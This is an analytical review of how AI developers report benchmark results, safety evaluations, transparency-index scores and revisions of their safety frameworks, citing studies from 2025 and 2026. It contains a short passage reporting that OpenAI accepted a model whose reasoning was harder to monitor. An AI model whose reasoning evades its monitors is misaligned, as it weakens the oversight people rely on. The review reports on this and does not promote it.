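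Rankings can overstate the leader even if every developer submits only one model, because readers pick out the highest score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points were probably luck. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. A developer can therefore truthfully announce a record even if its new model is no better than the old leader.

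### Meta's 27 private versions

The best-documented case of testing many versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and identified which developers had entered unreleased models. Meta had tested 27 versions shortly before it launched Llama 4, Google had tested ten, and no academic laboratory had tested any. The developers could try several versions privately and publish a score only for the one they released.

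To see how much this could help, the team simulated a developer choosing the best of many versions. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They also tested models from Cohere, a competing developer, on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

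LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. LMArena points out that the simulation's results depend on the assumed variation among versions, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It estimates that a developer that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in. LMArena also says that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test privately.

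LMArena has a stake in the question, but an independent estimate supports its answer. Messing resampled 4,676 Arena contests and found that luck alone would give the best of 27 versions 45 extra points when a typical model had 163 votes. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so at 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch, the gain would be 45 × √(163/3,464), or about 10 points. This matches Messing's projection. The same reasoning gives about 12 points for LMArena's example.

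Luck is only part of the advantage of private testing, which also lets a developer find the version that Arena voters actually like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a benchmark should help people find good models. The programmer Simon Willison objected that letting companies test dozens of models and discard the bad scores encourages them to tailor models to the leaderboard. Discarding scores also hides how often a company's models do badly. Someone looking at Llama 4's score could not tell whether Meta had tried one version or 27.

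Singh and colleagues also argued that the biggest companies benefited from receiving more of the leaderboard's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. Training on such data improved a model's relative performance by up to 112% on a separate test of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge. LMArena rightly replied that this does not show a model would improve as much on the Arena itself.

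LMArena promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. This would correct for a score inflated by luck, but a model tailored to voters would keep its advantage. The episode shows that Meta was willing to use every advantage the rules allowed in a popularity contest. It is weak evidence of what Meta would do if safety conflicted with revenue.

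### When the results do not settle the claim

A developer can publish all its results and still not explain why they support its verdict. This was Stein-Perlman's main complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June 2025, and the o3 card is a good example. OpenAI reported four biology tests. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological weapons, an ability that would put them above the High threshold, but concluded that o3 was still below that threshold.

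These statements are compatible, because a model might know more than an expert and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. But if so, the tests could not establish which side of the threshold o3 was on, and OpenAI did not say what evidence would have. It could, for example, have stated in advance that a model would count as High if it beat experts on three tests, unless a trial with novices showed no benefit. Without such a rule, readers could not tell whether the same scores might have supported the opposite verdict.

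Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's reports had similar gaps. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. When it wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned that one set of biology tests had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. In its report on Claude 4, it said that its models were below the threshold on those tests but left out the earlier warning. Anthropic knew about the limitation, so it did not omit the warning out of ignorance, though it may have done so out of haste.

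Some readers of the post defended the companies. One argued that very high thresholds are reasonable because the tests require neither long memory nor continued learning, and so exaggerate how useful a model would be in practice. The same reader still wanted Anthropic to explain why it treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous but not Claude Sonnet 4. If the tests measure danger so poorly, a company needs another reason to call a model safe. Another reader asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Stein-Perlman had no general answer, and doubted that test results influenced companies' decisions much.

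All three companies left out the explanations, so the omission is little help in judging which of them cared most about safety. A change in one company's practice, such as Anthropic dropping its warning, is more informative.

Documents from 2026 fix some of this. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI counts a refusal as success at the task when it tests GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. Refusals therefore can't hide what the model is able to do, and any error is likely to overstate the danger. Outsiders can also test some models without their filters. SecureBio had a week with two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported that the model beat every expert human score on its tests of biological knowledge.

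In biology, developers now rely less on claiming that their models lack dangerous abilities. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), Meta judges the chemical and biological risk from its Muse Spark model to be probably high before safeguards and acceptable after them. By August 2025, Stein-Perlman had noticed companies starting to rely on safeguards in this way.

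Readers also need to know how strong the safeguards have to be, and the rule for deciding that can be hard to find. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. It released Astra anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Because OpenAI set this limit at Astra's own level, the limit could not have constrained Astra's release. As Martino Lena points out, better science will not by itself determine how much loss is acceptable.

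### Reporting standards and how well companies meet them

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist to make these choices visible in reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Under the checklist, a report should describe the questions and give an example, identify the exact model version and active safeguards, and explain the elicitation. It should also include margins of error, a human comparison, and the results that would have changed the verdict. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation.

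Reed and colleagues, who all helped write the checklist, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before the checklist, so the scores reflect the developers' existing habits rather than compliance with a known standard. Even counting criteria met only in part, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any of Claude Opus 4's tests. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any of Gemini's. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one of o3's tests and 8 of 22 for another.

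Between them, the companies met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly. For the virology test, Google DeepMind published margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores but no margins of error. Secrecy is a weak reason for these gaps, since a rival had published each missing item. No company met the other seven criteria, and none gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation or said what results would have overturned its conclusion.

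A company could satisfy the checklist and still report selectively, because it has to state how many times it ran a test but not how many other versions of the model it tried. It could test five versions and publish only the best result. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that the checklist measures the quality of the reporting, not of the tests.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and flags whether each result is reproducible, well documented, independent and comparable with others. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

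For 98.2% of model and test combinations, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the software did not read, so the figures could overstate how much went unreported. Even so, readers can seldom check a developer's figure against anyone else's. They often lack information about outside evaluators too. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

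### Why page counts mislead

Counting pages is much easier than checking for these details. In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom gathered 22 model and system cards, totalling roughly 476,000 words, for *Model cards...collect 'em all?*. They reported that the average system card had about 30,700 words. The average across all 22 documents is only about 21,600, so those labelled as model cards must be much shorter. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, which is still below the system card average because Anthropic's long reports raise it.

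Some of the difference between companies comes only from how they divide information among documents. Samadi notes that Google DeepMind split its case for releasing Gemini 3 Pro among a short model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods. Anyone who looked only at the card would miss most of the argument. Anthropic likewise supplemented the short hacking chapter in the Mythos Preview card with a separate post.

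A long report may still lack what a reader needs to check it. The Claude 4 card had 124 pages, yet none of its biology tests met even half of the STREAM criteria. Length is most informative when a company has been publishing almost nothing. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model to come with an extensive card, which gave outsiders some claims to test.

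## What audits of model documentation have found missing

Instead of counting pages, researchers can get a better comparison of developers by listing specific facts and checking which ones each has published. The best-known such list is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses. The index covers much more than safety, including data workers' pay and the water used in training.

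### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about whether a company has made a particular fact public. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern its use after release. Each indicator is worth one point for disclosure, whatever the fact disclosed, so a company that admits to paying its data workers badly can earn the same point as one that reports paying them well.

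In April 2025 the team asked 23 developers to write reports answering the 100 questions about their flagship models, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents itself, with help from an AI agent. The agent did better than the human searchers on an average of 13 indicators per company and worse on eight. People searching alone could therefore have recorded some facts as missing when they were on a company's website.

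Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89% of cases and discussed the rest. Every company then saw its scores and could correct or add to the record, even if it had not written a report. Companies revised their entries for 19 indicators on average, which helped raise the average score by about 10 points.

Because of this exchange, a gap in the index is less likely to be an oversight than a gap in a system card. Companies also disclose more when asked. In 2024, the first year companies wrote their own reports, they each published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. An earlier study had found that, of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would secure their models, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections against theft, some for the first time.

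### Scores from 2023 to 2025

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, so much of the rise that year came from the new reports. The table shows the 2025 scores and a separate count for the ten indicators on a model's risks and safeguards.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Risk and safeguard indicators met, out of 10 | Who wrote the first report |
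|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 3 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Researchers |
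| xAI | 14 | 0 | Researchers |

One passage in the paper gives lower scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) than the table does, but only the table's figures match the published average.

The average score fell from 58 to 41, but both the indicators and the list of companies changed between editions. In 2025 the team wrote 55 new indicators, altered 36 and left nine unchanged. Some became stricter. A company no longer earns a point, for example, for describing a language model as capable of "text generation". Four of the companies were new, and they averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only 5 or 6 points, so roughly two thirds of the overall fall comes from scoring different companies. The stricter indicators probably explain part of the rest.

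The drops at Meta, from 60 to 31, and OpenAI, from 49 to 35, are harder to dismiss, because both companies wrote their own reports in both years and faced the same new questions as Amazon and Google, which lost only 2 and 6 points. The new questions may have suited Meta and OpenAI unusually badly, but both also stopped disclosing some things they had disclosed before. Among the six companies in all three editions, they had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. Mistral fell even further, from 55 to 18, but it had also stopped writing its own report and moved to a flagship model whose parameters it keeps private. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

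Companies have also become less willing to take part in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% of those contacted in 2025. One that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest-scoring companies all sell to businesses.

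The latest edition the summary lists is from December 2025. A journal published the same paper in 2026, so a citation to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refers to the 2025 scores.

### More about abilities than risks

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities when they released it, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did the same for its risks. Only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that good results on ability tests help sell a model, while results on risks could encourage lawsuits. Careful and careless companies both have these incentives, so leaving out risk results is only weak evidence of carelessness.

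Even the results of ability tests were hard to check. Two companies published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much of the test material was in its model's training data, and this overlap can inflate scores.

The largest American developers scored close together. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an AI safety industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the companies coordinated, and suggest that each wants to avoid an embarrassingly low score but has little reason to aim for a high one. In signalling terms, these companies largely pool. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic earned the point on 13 of the other 15.

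But these companies differ much more on the ten indicators for risks and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each met seven, Amazon five, Google three and Meta one. OpenAI disclosed more about risk than Google or Amazon, even though its total is lower than theirs. These ten indicators are therefore a better guide to safety posture than the total, but still a rough one, because ten is a small number and a company gets no credit for risk results that it publishes well after a release.

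### Who reports on social harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers and outsiders publish about seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. It covers the documents that developers published with 186 models, plus 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders.

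The auditors scored each topic from 0 to 3. A document got 0 for saying nothing about the topic, 1 for a vague claim of having checked for a problem, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation properly. The scale measures how much a document explains, so a badly designed test could still score 3 if the document described it fully.

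Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but part of this gap comes from the study's method. The team scored developers on all seven topics and gave them a zero for each one they ignored. Outsiders seem to be included only where they had evaluated something, so they got no zeros for models they never tested. The team also kept only peer-reviewed papers from its literature search, and such papers have to explain their methods.

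The documents that developers published at release average about 0.56, but in 67% of cases they contain nothing on the topic. Without those cases, the average is about 1.7, by a rough calculation from the paper's tables. Outsiders still explain their evaluations more fully, but the gap shrinks from nearly two points to about one.

Outsiders also cannot fill every gap. Only 8% of the release documents contained anything about data and moderation labour, and the team found no outside evaluations of it. Outsiders usually have to rely on companies to disclose whom they hire and what they pay.

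The next table combines the paper's quarterly averages for release documents into years.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Number of models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |

Environmental reporting fell sharply in 2023 and again in 2025. Developers had already shown that they could report their environmental impact, so the decline is unlikely to mean that they couldn't measure it. But a developer could score 1 for environmental reporting just by disclosing its hardware or training time, from which outsiders might estimate emissions, so part of the decline may reflect growing secrecy about how companies build models.

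The fall in bias reporting was smaller and less steady. In the third quarter of 2025 the average was 1.09, the highest since early 2023, although only 11 models came out that quarter. Because the mix of developers also changed over these years, Reuel and colleagues compared successive models from the same companies and found declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic.

### What people inside the industry said

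Most evidence about why developers omit information is indirect, but Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, and some described deliberate omissions. One, who designs models at a company in the United States, said the company considers bias to a reasonable extent but that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another, who develops evaluations at a company in Canada, said the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies report nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

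The first statement is stronger evidence because the speaker said "we", while the second speaker was generalising about companies. The first also shows how easily readers can misjudge an omission. The employee said the company had done some work on bias and kept quiet about it for political reasons, but someone who saw little about bias in the company's documents might conclude that it had ignored the subject or found something terrible.

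The same employee said that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". When a company skips an evaluation for this reason, it has no result to hide. An academic added that businesses worry about toxic output because it can damage their reputation, and that bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to that risk. This may help explain why documents covered sensitive content more consistently than any other topic.

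Other explanations from interviewees included a shortage of research staff, the time it takes to design new evaluations, and the difficulty of measuring bias when its meaning depends on the setting. Developers could have any of these problems and still care about the harm.

Readers cannot tell from the interviews how common each motive is. Only five of the ten people worked for companies, and the others came from non-profit organisations, universities and a civil society group. The researchers found interviewees through their own professional contacts and then those people's contacts. Under the interview guide, interviewers were to show the graphs of reporting trends before asking why the trends were occurring, which could prompt people to offer explanations for decisions they had not seen. One of the researchers chose the quotations. Because the speakers are anonymous, readers also can't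 connect any of these motives to a particular developer.

### Missing, or published somewhere else

The largest surveys of documentation have looked only at model cards. A 2024 study by Liang and colleagues covered 32,111 of them and found that the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were among the least often filled in. Another survey, of 61,665 cards, found that only 16.8% had a section on ethics. But a developer that leaves a section blank may have published the information in a technical paper.

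In *ES-Trace*, an audit that summarises both surveys, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They examined 26 downloadable code-writing models from ten publishers, looking for evidence on 20 topics that they group under ethical sourcing, including licences, consent, wages and emissions. They first read only the model cards, then followed the cards' references to papers, dataset descriptions and other documents.

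An AI model answered five yes-or-no questions about each topic in each document. The first was whether the document mentioned the topic, and the last was whether it offered something verifiable, such as a figure or a link. The score was the number of yes answers before the first no. In a check of 230 scores, the model gave exactly the same score as human annotators an estimated 76% of the time.

The cards alone scored an average of 1.77 out of 5. The average rose to 2.58 when Xu and colleagues added the publishers' own documents listed in the cards' metadata, to 2.71 with other publisher documents linked in the text, and to 2.82 with documents by other organisations. The share of cases with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%, so nearly two fifths of the apparent gaps were facts that someone had published elsewhere.

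The extra documents revealed more about carbon emissions than about labour. Hugging Face, the website that hosts the models, provides a field for emissions. All 26 cards left it out, but several technical papers gave figures, and the paper for one version of OLMo 2 reported about 52 tonnes. Even after following every reference, the team found nothing about wages for 73% of models and nothing about working conditions for 85%. Together with the earlier finding that only 8% of release documents discuss data and moderation labour, this suggests that developers seldom publish such information anywhere.

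Reading the extra documents can also reverse an apparent trend. Between successive releases in the same model family, the cards alone showed 14 large declines in disclosure and 7 large improvements. With the references included, there were 7 large declines and 16 large improvements, although two of those improvements came from a paper that did not describe the model. For the OLMo models, the extra documents revealed a decline. The cards showed no change because they never reported emissions, but the technical reports gave figures for the first two generations and none for the third.

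The higher scores are somewhat generous. The team used the best score from any document, so adding documents could never lower a result. Some of the evidence also concerned a different model, such as the figures for two smaller versions that earned StarCoder2-15B full marks for emissions. IBM's Granite family rose from fourth of ten to first when the team added documents by other organisations, but those documents are little evidence of IBM's own willingness to disclose. The 2.71 figure is therefore better than 2.82 for judging a publisher's intentions.

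These results weaken conclusions that rest on model cards alone. Chae and colleagues, for instance, found few safety-related words in the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. In the new audit, Qwen's average rose from 1.15 to 2.10 once the team followed the references, but Qwen still ranked ninth of the ten families. The two studies cover different topics, but Qwen's documentation seems thin even when sources beyond the model cards are counted.

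The problem is smaller for the other two audits. Wan and colleagues searched all kinds of public material, and Reuel and colleagues pooled everything a developer published with a model. Both teams could still miss facts that came out later. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large, for example, appeared roughly six to 18 months after the models.

Developers may also disclose information privately. Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. If so, a public audit could find developers publishing less while regulators receive more information than before.

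### Reading a score as evidence of priorities

A company's score on the transparency index depends partly on how much work the company puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. To check whether the second group was more secretive, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on what a company has released publicly, such as a model's parameters or terms of use, rather than on what it discloses in a report. The first group averaged 4.6 of the six and the second 3.5, a much narrower gap. Companies that declined to write a report were therefore probably somewhat less open, but much of the difference in total scores may come from the report itself.

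Practice in answering the questions may also raise scores. In 2025 the team gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers followed their format. IBM still had to supply the facts, but another company with similar facts and less interest in the index could have scored lower. Anthropic's score of 46 is harder to interpret because the company did not write the first report but discussed its scores with the team at length. It still outscored four of the seven companies that wrote their own reports.

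Scores also varied with the type of customer. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may ask where the data came from and what tests the developer ran. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy on these grounds. Its score of 95 could show that disclosure helps it sell to banks and insurers, whatever priority it gives to safety when safety conflicts with sales.

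Companies with open flagship models averaged 50, and the others averaged 35. The gap is partly a result of the scoring, because publishing a model's parameters earns a point and makes the model's size and structure hard to keep secret. But three of the companies with open models, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30.

Some companies have much more to lose from disclosure than others. Wan and colleagues underrate this when they argue that such large differences between companies reflect choice more than outside pressure. They reason that IBM showed a company can disclose nearly everything. But IBM said that a Granite model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer reported a figure of $7 million to $8 million. The developers thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it, and Google argued that such figures could help competitors work out its methods. IBM's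 openness about a fairly cheap model does not show that it would be equally open about one that rivals badly wanted to copy.

Companies also differ in how they explain withholding information. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence answer for 27 indicators, saying the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals, such as the danger that attackers who knew where training data came from could tamper with it. A specific reason is more useful because outsiders can check whether it fits the information withheld.

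Omissions are most telling where secrecy would protect little. One indicator is whether a company has named the outside organisations it hired to evaluate its model's risks. Those names would be of little use to a rival or an attacker, and AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI all disclosed theirs. Google and Meta did not, although both filled in the questionnaire and had a chance to respond to their scores. They may have had no such evaluators to name, but they could easily have said so, and that would also be useful to know.

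## How developers revise their published safety commitments

Developers can rewrite their safety frameworks at any time. A framework constrains a developer only while outsiders know what the developer promised, and a reader who has only the current version won't notice that the developer dropped a promise last year.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety commitments that twelve developers had made as of late 2025. On commitments to share test results openly, scores ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it committed to inform the public, governments, its staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to tell governments about seriously dangerous models but did not promise to publish its results. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without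 interference.

Such scores go out of date when developers revise their policies. Anthropic's 77% was for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Two other developers changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were still working on their study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. By August it said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

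The Midas Project, a nonprofit, uses its AI Policy Watchtower to track edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits the companies did not announce. Its log shows that unannounced edits happen, but not what share of all edits they make up. Zhu (2026) measured that share in *Silent Revision*.

### Tracing a commitment between versions

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, gathered the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions. The collection has nine related documents and 43 framework files, including some that developers replaced without changing the version number. Seven developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions. From these, Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and compared them commitment by commitment.

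A commitment here is any statement that the developer will, intends to or may do something, or already does it as policy. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the newer one to see whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu then listed the commitments that had no predecessor.

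A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. Removing an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, while removing one that follows "for example" usually isn't. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another.

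Last, Zhu asked what a reader would learn from the developer's account of the revision without comparing the two texts. Zhu called a change announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the developer mentioned the subject but not the direction or substance, and silent if the developer did not even identify the subject. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve months, and wrote in its change log that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This was a partial announcement, because a reader would learn that the schedule had changed but not that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

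Zhu calculated two rates from these counts. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number that were silent, then

strict rate = (S + P)/M and lenient rate = S/M.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0. It announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not mention 27. The rate of unannounced changes is 67% (58 of 86) on a strict count, which includes the partially announced changes, and 31% (27 of 86) on a lenient count, which excludes them.

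Zhu gave Anthropic some benefit of the doubt even in the strict rate. Version 3.0 no longer lists deleting a model's trained parameters as a possible security response, as version 2.2 did. Anthropic's announcement didn't mention this, but it did say the company was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu counted that statement as announcing the change because it covered the whole class of commitments and indicated the direction of the change.

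Anthropic openly acknowledged its most important change, giving up its general promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Tests could no longer rule out biological risks from its models, but could not confirm them either. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety. A single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards in the old policy, since a RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". In the new policy, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay highly capable models only if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it does not.

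These reasons do not explain one change that Anthropic left out of its account, the removal of a list that takes little effort to keep and does not depend on what rivals do. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to maintain a list of capabilities that "may require stronger safeguards" than its baseline protections. The list had one entry, the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic said it would test for this ability, consult experts and consider releasing models that have it in stages or to limited groups. Version 3.0 (2026) has no such list, and its table of dangerous capabilities has no row for cyberattacks.

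Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, as the deleted passage had said it might. The deletion therefore did not mean that Anthropic had stopped worrying about cyberattacks. The passage had promised only to consider such limits, so removing it gave Anthropic little new freedom. But it did remove a statement that outsiders could have quoted if Anthropic had not restricted the release.

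Anthropic promised in version 3.0 to record the differences between versions in a change log. In the log's entry for version 3.0, Anthropic describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) provides redlines (copies with every edit marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, perhaps because a redline of an almost entirely new document would be hard to follow. A list of the commitments Anthropic had dropped would have been more useful.

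Redlines also show changes that summaries miss. When Anthropic released version 3.1, it described two clarifications and "a number of smaller edits for style and clarity". Zhu found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Anthropic's summaries left two of them unclear or unmentioned, including a change to the comparison that decides when a risk report must cover an unreleased model.

Anthropic documents some revisions more fully than others. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it keeps the original wording of goals it has completed or changed, with their dates and outcomes. It has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written for regulators. The current version's change log describes them, but outsiders can't check the log against the withdrawn texts.

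### Changed passages at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, according to text quoted by Zhu. The April 2025 version replaced this with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI gave no reason for the change and did not include it among the twelve items in its change log.

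In the same log, OpenAI does disclose that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. This is probably more embarrassing than the missing promise of outside access. If OpenAI were trying to hide unflattering changes, it would probably have hidden this one too, so the omission seems at least as likely to be a mistake as a deliberate choice.

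Google DeepMind changed its definition of AI that dangerously speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, the threshold applied if a model "can or has been used" to speed up development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, and the comparison is with "historical rates". Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions, according to the announcement quoted by Zhu, but Zhu regards the new definition as less precise, as do Stelling and colleagues.

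Removing "e.g. 2x" would not be material by itself under Zhu's rules, because it was only an example. But Google DeepMind also replaced a specific baseline with a vague one, and by dropping "can", it may have excluded a model that is able to speed up research but that nobody has yet used to do so. Outsiders now have less to check, whatever Google DeepMind's staff meant by "sharpened".

Meta has announced one loosening of its framework and made another without announcing it. In 2026 it stated in its change log that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A year earlier, it had replaced the file for version 1.1 with an edited copy with the same version number. The edits removed the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covered, so it no longer applied to models that only equalled the most capable ones.

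### The pattern across eight revisions

Developers published some account of their changes for eight of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced.

| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
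| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Overall, 252 of the 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading and 118 on the lenient one. These totals exclude the 88 material changes in the other four revisions, all by xAI, because it published no account of any of those revisions. Counting those changes as silent would raise the rate from 64% to 71% on the strict reading and from 30% to 43% on the lenient one.

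The rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework. If a developer rewrites a section containing five commitments and mentions only the section's general subject, that can count as five poorly announced changes. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation with whole sections, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

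Readers did not reliably learn more from longer explanations. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was about 14,300 words long and had a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long and had a rate of 48%. Zhu found that developers omitted less when they listed more separate items, with a correlation of −0.58. But eight revisions are too few to rule out chance, and the correlation shrinks to −0.13 after dividing the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover.

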